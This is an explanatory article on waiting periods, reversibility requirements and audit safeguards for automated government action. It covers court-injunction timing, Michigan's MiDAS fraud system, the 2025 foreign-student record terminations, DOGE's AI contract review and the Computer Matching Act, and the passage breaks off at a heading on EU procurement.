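# Waiting periods and reversibility requirements for automated government action

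## Background: the time between a government act and its review

A waiting period, or cooling-off period, is a fixed time that must pass after a public body announces an act and before the act takes effect. A reversibility requirement obliges the body to act in a way that someone can later undo. Both affect automated government action, which is any act that software decides or carries out for a public body, with or without human sign-off, and that has a legal or practical effect on people, money or records. For example, a program might stop ten thousand benefit payments overnight or issue fines from camera images.

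The worry behind such rules is that a government act may be finished before anyone can review it. Review means examination of the act by a court, legislature, inspector general, auditor or appeal body outside the office that ordered it. All of these reviewers need time to start, and if the act is over by then, they may be able to do little more than call it unlawful. Courts show the difficulty most clearly, because people turn to them when they want to stop a government act partway through.

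### From the act to the injunction

A US court reviews a government act only after somebody brings a case. A person or organisation harmed by the act has to learn of it, find a lawyer and file a complaint. The complaint must show that the court has jurisdiction, plausibly allege that the government broke the law, and ask for a remedy. The ordinary process after filing is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2020), a primer for legislators, federal civil cases took a median of 27 months from filing to trial, and an appeal took about nine months.

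A plaintiff who cannot wait that long asks for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The fastest and shortest kind is the temporary restraining order. It lasts no more than 14 days unless both sides agree to extend it or the court finds good cause, and a judge can issue it without hearing the government (Goldberg 2025, *Temporary Blocks*). A preliminary injunction can last for months or years while the case goes on, and the judge must hear the government first. To get one, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that refusing the order would hurt the plaintiff more than granting it would hurt the government, and that the order serves the public interest. Irreparable harm alone is not enough. In 2008, the Supreme Court accepted that Navy sonar exercises might injure marine mammals but concluded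 that stopping the exercises would do greater harm to the Navy.

When everything goes well, a court can review a government act within days. President Trump issued an order restricting birthright citizenship on January 20, 2025, and Washington and other states challenged it. The court granted a restraining order two days after the states asked and a preliminary injunction two weeks after that. But Trump's order was public, and the plaintiffs were state governments with lawyers on staff. Someone whose payment fails to arrive may need weeks to learn that the government stopped it.

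Most requests for a preliminary injunction also fail. Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions* describes a set of more than 12,000 federal orders in which judges denied 63% of requests. The set covers federal cases generally, so it is only a rough guide to suits against the government.

Winning in court does not always stop the act, either. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction may generally be no broader than needed to give the parties complete relief. Plaintiffs can still bring class actions, or ask a court to set aside an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies act. Courts also still issue some nationwide injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counts 34 from roughly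 the first five months of the second Trump administration and 16 more from the year after the ruling. But when a program acts on a million people at once, an order that protects only three of them leaves it running for the rest.

After a court rules against it, the government still has to comply. On January 31, 2025, a judge in Rhode Island barred the administration from enforcing a federal funding freeze against a group of states. *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) recounts that by February 10 the states had alleged that the government was not complying.

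### When the act is finished first

An injunction can only govern future conduct, so it cannot stop a demolition that has already happened. Bray (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to protect the remedies a court may want to order at the end of the case. Without one, a party can exploit slow litigation by tearing down a house or shipping a painting abroad before the court decides who owns it.

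In Bray's analysis, a court compares the expected irreparable harm of doing nothing with the expected irreparable harm that a mistaken order would do to the defendant and third parties. The expected harm of doing nothing can be written as *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the plaintiff wins and the court then wants the remedy at risk, and *L* is the loss that no later judgment could repair. Reparable harm is left out on both sides because the final judgment can deal with it. There are therefore two ways to help a slow court. Waiting periods keep the act from finishing before the court can rule, and reversibility requirements make *L* small, so that a late ruling matters less.

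The dispute over the White House ballroom, though unrelated to software, is a recent and well-documented example of a court case that began too late to prevent the act it challenged. In October 2025 the Trump administration demolished the East Wing to make room for the ballroom. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a private charity, says in its complaint that it wrote to three federal bodies on October 21 asking them to stop the demolition and got no answer. The wing was gone by the time the Trust sued on December 12, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*.

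Judge Richard Leon refused a restraining order five days later because the Trust had not shown that imminent irreparable harm warranted halting construction for 14 days (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's East Wing Construction Plans Can Continue, Judge Rules*, 2025). On February 26 he refused a preliminary injunction because the Trust seemed unlikely to win on the arguments it had made (Newsday, 2026). He granted one on March 31, and the government appealed soon afterward (Axios, *Trump's White House ballroom project halted by judge*, 2026). In August the two appeal judges in the majority, Millett and Garcia (2026), upheld the injunction.

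By then, the injunction had been on hold and construction had continued throughout the appeal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s ‘lightning speed’ outpaces the courts* (2026) describes a crew of 250 working 20 hours a day, seven days a week. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the project had passed the point of no return. On August 31 the Court let the work continue. ABC News' *SCOTUS greenlights White House ballroom construction* (2026) says the decision "all but guarantees" that the building will be substantially complete before any final judgment.

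Speed was not the only reason the challengers failed. Five justices thought that the Trust probably lacked standing (a direct enough interest in the matter to sue), which would have defeated the suit even if construction had been slow. An exchange at the appeal hearing in June was more telling. Judge Patricia Millett asked whether the courts could do nothing if the government bulldozed the Statue of Liberty quickly enough, and the government's lawyer answered that he thought that was true.

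The tactic is much older than AI. *Trump and Robert Moses* (Siegel, 2026) recalls how Moses, the official who remade New York City over several decades, cut down a stand of trees while a hearing he had agreed to was still pending. Cutting off funding can work in a similar way. The law professor Aziz Huq says in the Inquirer's article that the administration had cut off funding to recipients who depend on it, so that even a temporary loss discourages them from suing.

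### Restorable, compensable and irreversible acts

How much a late ruling can repair depends on the kind of act under review. An act is restorable if someone can bring back the earlier state in full. If a court finds that an agency unlawfully suspended an employee's computer account, an administrator can switch the account on again with every file in place. An act is compensable if nobody can fully restore the earlier state but a second act can offset the loss. Back pay replaces withheld salary, for example, but it does not undo the months the employee lived without it. An act is irreversible if neither restoration nor adequate compensation is possible. No order can make readers forget a leaked confidential file, which is why disclosure cases often begin with an emergency request. In early 2025, FBI agents obtained a restraining order, with the government's agreement, against the public release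 of a list of agents who had worked on the January 6 investigations.

The class of an act depends on law as well as technology. Financial loss is normally considered reparable, but in the birthright case the court treated the states' extra spending on medical care and social services as irreparable because the states could not recover it. Conversely, Bray points out that if a defendant posts a bond large enough to cover the plaintiff's losses, there may be no irreparable injury for an injunction to prevent. Timing also matters. An agency can restore an account that it suspended for an hour, but if the owner's deadline for an appeal passed during the suspension, restoring the account will not restore the chance to appeal.

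### Which part of the act the software does

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes AI in government as a pipeline of collection, analysis and execution. A slightly finer division is more useful for questions of delay: finding the cases, deciding what to do about each, drafting the order or notice, and executing it. In a round of dismissals, for example, a program searches personnel records for staff on probation, picks the ones to dismiss and writes the letters. It then executes the dismissals by sending the letters, closing the accounts and stopping the pay.

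Until that last step nothing has happened to anybody. The letters can sit in a folder for a month, and an official who has second thoughts can delete them. Only execution changes the world, so a waiting period needs to hold back execution alone, and the agency can let the earlier steps run as fast as its machines allow. (Searching for cases can do harm of its own if it involves copying personal data to new places, but then the copying is itself an act that the software has executed.)

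Rozenshtein's examples fall at different points along this line. FBI algorithms help find cases by assessing the threat level of thousands of tip-line calls a day. The federal cybersecurity agency's autonomous systems execute actions themselves, blocking more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. Rozenshtein also imagines an immigration system that identifies every visa overstay and generates the enforcement actions. Human officers perform the last step, carrying out those actions without reviewing them.

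None of this requires AI, since a short script can stop payments. An AI agent is an AI system that acts in other computer systems to reach a goal, rather than only producing text or advice, so a single agent can in principle handle a task from searching for cases through to execution. Some legal scholars define the term more narrowly. *Law-Following AI* (2025) reserves it for systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts.

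### Five devices

Five devices could narrow the gap between an act and its review:

- A waiting period stops an announced act from taking effect until a fixed time has passed. The people it affects can use the time to object or sue, and the agency can use it to catch its own mistakes.
- In a staged rollout the agency carries out the act on a small share of cases first. It widens the act only after checking how those cases went.
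- Reversible design means building software so that an operator can undo what it did, for instance by hiding a deleted record for some months before erasing it. It helps only with what stays inside the agency's own systems.
- A preserved audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system did, on whose authority and with what data, in the hands of someone other than the agency whose acts it records. Without it a reviewer may be unable to tell what there is to undo.
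- A presumption against irreversible steps puts the burden on the agency to justify any automated act that nobody could restore or compensate. If the agency cannot do so, the software may not take the step.

The waiting period and the presumption apply before the act. A staged rollout helps during it, by limiting how many people an error reaches before someone notices. Reversible design and the audit log help afterwards, although engineers have to build both in advance and the log has to run during the act. These safeguards are poor substitutes for one another, because a month's delay doesn't help a person who never hears of the act, and even a perfect log can't undo the leak of a file. Canada already combines several such safeguards in a scheme that grades automated decision systems from I to IV.

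In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda from May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask how courts can keep injunctions effective when AI lets the executive act at a speed and scale that existing judicial processes cannot match. They fear that injured citizens will have to rely on remedies after the fact, which are hard to secure against the federal government and may be "completely inadequate". They also ask whether engineers could build government AI that complies with court orders automatically, and when the friction of human decision-making is essential to liberty.

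These questions are open, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. They do not oppose AI in government, and some of them would give it an expansive role. They also concede that the most advanced systems had not yet transformed how the executive branch works, and they expect the government to keep adopting software more slowly than private firms for some time.

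## Does AI make government action faster than earlier bulk processing?

O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI, being both fast and obedient, will carry out orders before courts can review them. An order from the president now passes through thousands of officials, some of whom stall, refuse or tell a journalist. AI agents would do none of these things unless required to, so one instruction could take effect everywhere at once.

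Rozenshtein argued in the 2025 lecture that practical obstacles have always limited presidents more than the Constitution has. One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. Scarce resources also restrain law enforcement. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would spend their limited time on serious cases, so a machine that pursued every violation would punish far more people than Congress intended.

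Computers have sent government notices in bulk for decades, and in February 2025 federal agencies fired thousands of probationary employees largely by form letter. If carrying out decisions was already this quick, AI can add much speed only to the steps that were slow before. Two mass actions, one by Michigan and one by the federal government, show which steps those were.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

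Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to automatically accuse people of benefit fraud and penalise them. The agency badly needed money. In 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor found that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

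The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* sets out how the system worked, drawing on the complaint of people it accused:

1. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. It spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over every week, so someone who worked in January and truthfully reported no income in March looked like a liar. Australia's Robodebt scheme later relied on similar averaging.
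2. The system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It gave no reason for the suspicion. Many claimants had stopped drawing benefits years earlier and no longer checked the account.
3. If the claimant did not reply, or picked one of certain answers, the system recorded a finding of deliberate fraud.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times their value. Someone who had drawn $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest. The state could then seize tax refunds and garnish wages.

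Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, learned of a 2014 accusation in 2015, when the agency refused a new claim.

The program followed logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). It used them to find cases, decide them, produce notices and start collection. But some of the harm came from state law, which set the fourfold penalty, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

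The Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that a first official review covered 22,427 of the accusations and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. That figure became famous, but the final review was larger and reversed a somewhat smaller share. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer had referred the case to an investigator.

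The error rate was therefore much lower when humans were involved, although the referred cases may have differed from the start, and 44% is still very high. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. It began refunding more than $20.8 million.

In February 2017 Michigan settled a federal lawsuit over letting a computer decide unemployment fraud cases. The settlement made binding the changes that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had begun in August 2015, when it ended the practice and required trained staff to review each case. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it also promised to send findings by post as well as email and to hold off collection while an appeal was pending. Separately, Michigan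 passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

MiDAS was not especially fast. It made 40,195 computer-only findings over 22 months, or about 60 a day, which a modest office could have matched. Its procedure also included delays, which later helped officials in court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ended the case against two agency supervisors, partly because the state had offered the four remaining plaintiffs several procedural protections before taking any benefits. The harm reached so many people because they often did not know they had been accused and the program ran for almost two years.

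### The foreign-student records

The second case moved much faster. In spring 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the federal database that tracks foreign students. Universities and officials treat a SEVIS record as proof of a student's legal status, so terminating it can end the student's right to work and expose them to arrest.

The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* dates the start of the operation to mid-March. Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, explained it to Judge Ana Reyes in April (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Staff ran just under 1.3 million student names in batches through the National Crime Information Center, a police database that also covers missing persons and people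 whose charges prosecutors dropped. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with contractors, spent two to three weeks on this. They got more than 16,000 hits and cut these to about 6,400 after checking whether the students were the people in the records.

The staff sent the names to the State Department in spreadsheets as they finished them. State returned its answers over at least three weeks and revoked about 3,000 visas. The emails about one batch show how little time each decision took. Watson sent 735 names at 4:58 pm on April 1. State replied at 3:35 pm the next day, asking Homeland Security to terminate the records of students who had no valid visa. It did not request this for students with valid visas. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security division chief ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone on the list.

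(A judge in California later attributed the fifteen minutes to the State Department, but the times on the emails place them at Homeland Security.)

Akshar Patel, the plaintiff before Reyes, was on that list because of a reckless-driving citation that a Texas court had dismissed. Watson maintained that staff had examined the criminal history in each record. Reyes thought a warning letter would have prevented the error, because Patel's lawyers would have replied that he still had legal status. When Reyes remarked that deporting everyone caught speeding would leave very few people in the country, Watson answered that he did not know that the government currently had the capacity. Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this kind of practical limit.

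Counts of the terminations differ. Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas* gives about 4,700. A government witness quoted in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) estimated 5,500 between January and early May, compared with about six in all of 2024.

The courts responded quickly by their own standards:

- ICE terminated Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's record on April 4 over a shoplifting charge that had been dismissed two years before. Bushireddy sued on April 11 and won a restraining order on April 21, 17 days after the termination.
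- In California, an anonymous student lost a record on March 28, sued on April 7 and asked for emergency relief on April 16. The judge granted it the next day, day 20, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*.
- In Georgia, 17 students sued on April 11 and 116 more joined four days later. The law firm Fredrikson reports that on April 18 the judge ordered the government to restore their status, backdated to March 31.

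On April 25 the government told the California court that it had begun restoring records generally. That was three weeks after Bushireddy's termination and four weeks after the anonymous student's. No one can delete a record's history in SEVIS, so the termination still shows even after restoration, and Bushireddy's visa remained revoked. In 2026 the court in Washington ruled the termination unlawful.

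Watson described database searches and spreadsheets, with no mention of AI. The last step, changing a field from "active" to "terminated", was already quick. Matching the names and passing lists between departments took about six weeks if the two stages ran one after the other, and less if they overlapped. An AI agent with access to both databases might do that work in hours. But the weeks of preparation did not help the students, because nobody had told them the government was checking their names. The involvement of dozens of people did not stop the operation either, though the courts later found it unlawful. Slow work by officials protects the public when someone inside objects or outsiders hear about the work, and neither happened soon enough here.

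### What AI did in the federal government

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in early 2025, used AI on both staff and contracts. In January 2025 the administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and according to Rozenshtein, DOGE used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to review and classify the replies. A later email asked employees to list what they had achieved that week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was "mission critical". Classifying replies is part of finding cases, while judging whether a job is critical is much closer to deciding who keeps it. Rozenshtein does not report that a model dismissed anyone.

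More is known about DOGE's review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), because ProPublica obtained the code for the tool it used. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined DOGE's work there on March 17, 2025 and wrote the first version of the tool the next day. The tool prompted a language model to label a contract "munchable" if the department could do without it. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and it valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

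In that case AI found the contracts and recommended what to do. Lavingia and the department both say that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the nearly 600 contracts the department had since cancelled were on the list. It is hard to judge how good the human review was. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to end, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters.

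The VA tool is better evidence for the speed argument than either of the mass actions above. The president had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had at least 76,000. A conventional program can match names or compare two income figures, but it can't read a contract and judge whether a hospital needs it. Lavingia said that doing this by hand in 30 days was impossible. A language model could do it in that time, though badly, so a kind of decision that used to require someone to read every case could now be made in bulk. Some of the errors came from using old models and cutting off the text, and a better system would not repeat them.

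Other uses of AI were more modest. Fortune (2025) described a chatbot for the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. About 150 workers tried it in February before a wider release. An internal memo warned staff not to enter non-public information and suggested using the chatbot to draft emails, summarise text and write code, which are drafting tasks at most.

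AutoRIF shows how easily people mistake ordinary software for AI. The Pentagon wrote it more than 25 years ago to support reductions in force, the federal term for mass layoffs. It reads personnel data, applies the rules on seniority and veteran status, and lists the employees an agency may lay off. In early 2025, DOGE had developers rebuild it as a web application, the Workforce Reshaping Tool. Kunkler (2025), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote during the rebuilding that it was unclear whether the tool involved AI. *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025), from the Office of Personnel Management, describes a tool that guides agencies through the layoff process.

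*DOGE-led software revamp to speed US job cuts* (Reuters, 2025) reports that human resources staff still did most layoffs by hand, using spreadsheets, when the new version of the software was about to be released. By then, some 260,000 federal workers had already taken buyouts, retired early or lost their jobs. The software finds cases much faster than staff can, but people decide on the layoffs and carry them out. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy, told Reuters that automating bad assumptions produces a far larger error than one person could.

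Federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses, and Rozenshtein reports that generative AI uses rose ninefold in a single year. This is strong evidence that agencies are adopting generative AI but weak evidence that they are acting faster, because a chatbot that edits emails and an agent that stops payments would each count as one use.

AI acts on its own mainly in cybersecurity, for example by blocking suspicious connections. Rozenshtein imagines a much graver case, in which a military AI detects an intrusion and disables a foreign power's networks within three minutes, before any officer knows of it. In the cases involving staff and contracts, AI helped choose the targets, but people took the final step. Consistent with this, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch, but they argue that many of the dangers require only systems that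 already exist or that companies are now building.

### How much a delay saves

A simple model shows why speed matters so much to the design of a waiting period. Suppose that a government announces on day 0 that it will act against *M* people. It waits *W* days and then handles *r* cases a day, until a court order stops it on day *T*. The number of acts it completes is

min(*M*, *r* × max(0, *T* − *W*))

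The government has *T* − *W* days to act, or none if the court order comes before the waiting period ends. It can't complete more than *M* acts, however fast it works.

If an agency sets out to stop 140,000 payments and a court order halts the work on day 14, an office that processes 2,000 cases by hand each day will have completed 28,000 with no waiting period. A ten-day wait leaves it four days to work, so it completes 8,000. A system that needs less than an hour for the whole job completes all 140,000 in both cases, because even with the wait it starts and finishes on day 10.

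| Waiting period | 2,000 cases a day | 20,000 cases a day | All cases within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| 7 days | 14,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| 10 days | 8,000 | 80,000 | 140,000 |
| 14 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A waiting period spares people only when *W* is greater than *T* − *M*/*r*, where *M*/*r* is the time the whole job takes. The manual office would need 70 days for the job, so every day of delay spares 2,000 people. At 20,000 cases a day, the job takes a week, and the first seven days of delay spare nobody. At machine speed, a delay spares everyone if it lasts as long as the court takes to respond, but almost nobody if it is shorter.

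The student cases give realistic values for *T*. The orders for Bushireddy and the anonymous student came 17 and 20 days after the terminations, and the Georgia order came 18 days after the date to which it restored the students' status. A fast system that waited 14 days would have finished before any of these orders. But these students had no warning. Bushireddy needed a week to sue, and the court took ten more days. A public announcement would have let lawyers prepare a single case for everyone. The court took only two days in the case of the birthright citizenship order, which was public. However, a long wait might slow the court down, since a judge may see no emergency while the harm is still weeks away.

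The model also assumes that one order halts the action for everyone. The first orders in the student cases protected only the people who had sued, and since *Trump v. CASA* that is often all a court can do. For everyone else, *T* is the day a court issues a broader ruling or the government gives up.

It also assumes that the people affected know what is happening. MiDAS affected only about 60 people a day (*r*), but it did so for roughly 670 days (*T*). Holding back each finding for ten days would have spared about 600 of the 40,000 people.

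## Waiting periods already in law

Mandatory delay is much older than AI. US agencies must wait before putting a new rule into effect, dismissing most civil servants, or cutting a benefit because of a computer match. Public bodies in the European Union must wait before signing a contract. Some of these delays apply once to a whole policy. Others start when a particular person receives a notice, so that person at least knows the waiting period has begun. The foreign students had no such warning, and neither did many of the people Michigan accused of fraud.

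### New rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must publish a substantive rule (one that changes people's rights or duties) at least 30 days before it takes effect. During that time, people can prepare to comply, petition the agency to change the rule, or sue. The delay doesn't apply to policy statements, interpretations or rules that lift a restriction, and an agency can skip it for good cause. If the agency enforces a rule too early, a court may set the rule aside or treat it as taking effect 30 days after publication.

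The Congressional Review Act adds a longer delay for major rules, broadly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. An agency must send each new rule to Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A major rule cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the agency publishes it, whichever is later. The president can bring the date forward on a few grounds, such as national security or an imminent threat to health.

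The 60 days give Congress time to pass a resolution of disapproval. As GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explains, if the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force, and the agency can't issue a substantially similar one unless a later law allows it. But the president can veto the resolution, so the delay does little to stop a rule that the sitting president wants. The Act also bars judicial review of omissions under it, and most courts have concluded that nobody can sue over an agency's failure to send a rule to Congress.

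These delays do not cover most of what software would execute, because they apply to rules and not to individual actions such as stopping one person's pay. The 30-day requirement also exempts matters relating to agency personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. It would not prevent an agency from deciding in the morning to end a whole class of grants and having software end them that afternoon.

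### Dismissals

Under the U.S. Code, a federal agency must give an employee 60 days' written notice before laying them off in a reduction in force, and must also notify the employee's union, if there is one. The notice must state how the employee ranks against colleagues and how the agency determined the ranking. This is useful when software such as the Workforce Reshaping Tool helps draw up the layoff list, because the employee can spot a mistake, such as a missing year of service, while still on the payroll.

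If the layoffs would affect a significant number of people, the agency must also warn state and local governments 60 days ahead. Congress wanted to give these governments time to help the unemployed, but they also have lawyers on staff.

The president may shorten the notice period for federal layoffs in response to unforeseeable events, but never to less than 30 days. In practice, agencies apply to the Office of Personnel Management for the shorter period, according to *Reductions in Force* (2025), a guide by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. Employees who think their agency broke the rules have 30 days to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal staff, which can invalidate the layoffs.

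A different procedure applies when an agency wants to remove a tenured employee for misconduct or poor work. Under the U.S. Code's *Cause and procedure* (2019), the employee gets at least 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, and at least seven days to answer. The agency can shorten the 30 days if it has reasonable cause to believe that the employee committed a crime punishable by imprisonment. The notice period starts when the agency proposes the removal, so the employee can answer before it decides, whereas in a reduction in force the agency decides before it sends the notice. The employee can appeal a removal to the same board, and the agency must keep the papers and give them to the board on request.

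Probationary staff, who are usually in their first year, generally lack this protection. An agency can dismiss them for poor performance with a letter that takes effect at once. But if the agency is cutting posts, it owes them 60 days' notice, because the law on reductions in force covers almost every employee of an executive agency, including those on probation. The stated reason for dismissal therefore mattered a great deal in the mass firings of probationary staff in February 2025.

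### The Computer Matching Act

The closest precedent for regulating automated government action is the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Congress wrote it for cases where a computer compares two sets of records and flags someone who may be receiving money they shouldn't.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the history behind the 1988 Act in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). In the 1960s, officials proposed a federal data centre that would combine agencies' records on individuals. After a public outcry, Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal records. The 1988 Act amended it to deal with matching.

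The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 makes agencies wait twice, once before a matching program starts and again before they act against anyone it identifies. Under the current U.S. Code, the agencies must first sign a written agreement covering the program's purpose and legal basis, the records they will compare, and what they know about the accuracy of those records. The agreement can't take effect until 30 days after they send it to two congressional committees. A Data Integrity Board at each agency must also approve it. The board consists of the agency's own senior officials, including the inspector general if there is one, so it is at best a partly independent check. An ordinary agreement lasts up to 18 months, and the board can renew it for one more year.

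Once the program is running, an agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally deny someone's benefit because of a match until it has taken three steps:

1. It independently verifies the information. If the match concerns income or an asset, this includes confirming the amount, whether the person could actually use it, and when they had it.
2. It sends the person a notice of its findings and explains that they can contest them.
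3. It waits until the person's time to respond has run out. If the benefit program has no response period of its own, the wait is 30 days from the day the agency sends the notice.

Checking when the person had the income would have exposed the averaging error in Michigan's MiDAS system. Verification also limits speed. In the model from the previous section, the notice period sets *W*, and the need to investigate each case keeps *r* low. However, the Act doesn't require a human to investigate. An AI agent that could write to an employer, read the reply and compare the dates might satisfy the Act, and *r* would then rise again.

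The default waiting period of 30 days is longer than courts took to issue their first orders in the student cases. But a program's own rules can shorten it. If they give people ten days to respond, the agency may act after ten days.

There are two main exceptions. The board can excuse the agency from verifying information if it covers only a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid them, and the board is highly confident in it. The agency can also act without waiting if it decides on its own that the delay might harm public health or safety.

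### Gaps in the Act

The Act's protection is strong where it applies, but it applies to few of the automated acts in dispute today:

- It protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it could not have helped the foreign students.
- At least one side of the comparison must be a federal system of records. MiDAS compared state claims with employers' records, so the Act probably did not reach it.
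- It covers benefits to individuals, debts arising from those benefits, and federal personnel and payroll records. Fines, visas and company contracts fall outside it.
- Congress has exempted some kinds of matching altogether, including matches for tax administration and, since 2010, the health department's searches for fraud, waste and abuse.

The Act has another gap because it was written for computers that find suspicious cases by comparing databases. A language model could instead read the case files in a single database and infer that some recipients are ineligible. The Act would not require any of the three steps in that case, because this involves no matching.

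The sanctions are also weak. An agency that supplies data must stop if it has reason to believe the recipient is ignoring the rules, but both agencies usually answer to the same president. A person who loses a benefit too early can win damages only by proving the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. The minimum award is $1,000. The Privacy Act lets courts order an agency to correct or release a record but has no equivalent provision for restoring a benefit, so people who want one restored have to use other laws, especially the Administrative Procedure Act.

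### What the 2025 orders changed

On March 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and to let agencies share and combine them. The White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025) also gave agencies 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that hindered sharing. The order applied only as far as the law allowed and did not mention computer matching, so the Act stayed in force.

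Five days later, in the order *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, Trump told the Treasury to waive the Act's requirement for matching agreements wherever the law permitted. The order cited GAO's estimate that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

Congress had already created the waiver power in a 2020 law, the U.S. Code's *Do Not Pay Initiative*. The law covers a Treasury system that checks payees against death records and other databases before the government pays them. The waiver runs from September 10, 2025 to September 10, 2029, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025). In 2026, the federal health department (HHS) cited the waiver in a notice for a matching program.

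The waiver mostly affects the wait before a program starts. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, which Russell Vought (2025) issued as the president's budget director, sets the waiver's conditions. Agencies no longer need a full matching agreement, so they also avoid the 30-day wait after sending one to Congress. They must still report the program to Congress, publish a notice and allow 30 days for public comment. They must also still verify the findings about each person, notify that person and give them a chance to contest the findings.

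Agencies sign a simpler data-sharing agreement with the Treasury in place of the matching agreement. Vought's list of minimum contents omits several things that a matching agreement must contain, including three that an outside reviewer would want: the program's legal basis, any assessments of the records' accuracy, and a guarantee that GAO can see the records it needs to check compliance.

The *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2026, would stop counting some Treasury checks that return only a yes or no as matching programs. An agency could submit no more than 20 requests at a time for any one program and could keep the results for only 30 days. The bill would still forbid officials to act against someone solely because of such a check. But the individual waiting period applies only to matching programs, so people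 flagged by these checks might lose their right to it.

A third order, on elections, led agencies to skip a waiting period. The Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE, a system that other government agencies use to check immigration status. On May 22, 2025, the department expanded SAVE to cover US-born citizens, use Social Security records and let states search in bulk. The Privacy Act requires 30 days' notice and a chance to comment before an agency puts records to a new use, but the department did not publish its notice until October 31.

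The League of Women Voters and others sued in September 2025. Judge Sooknanan at first refused to suspend the expanded SAVE system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through it, and some of the League's members lost their registrations after SAVE wrongly identified them as non-citizens. On June 22, 2026, 13 months after the expanded system launched, the judge set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act. The appeals court refused to pause the ruling, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump administration effort to reinstate SAVE voter purge database* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy group that was one of the plaintiffs. The government then asked the Supreme Court to pause it.

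The breach therefore had no legal consequence for more than a year. The 1988 Act's verification and notice requirements for benefit recipients would not have helped these voters either, because voter registration is not a payment or assistance in kind.

### The EU's procurement standstill

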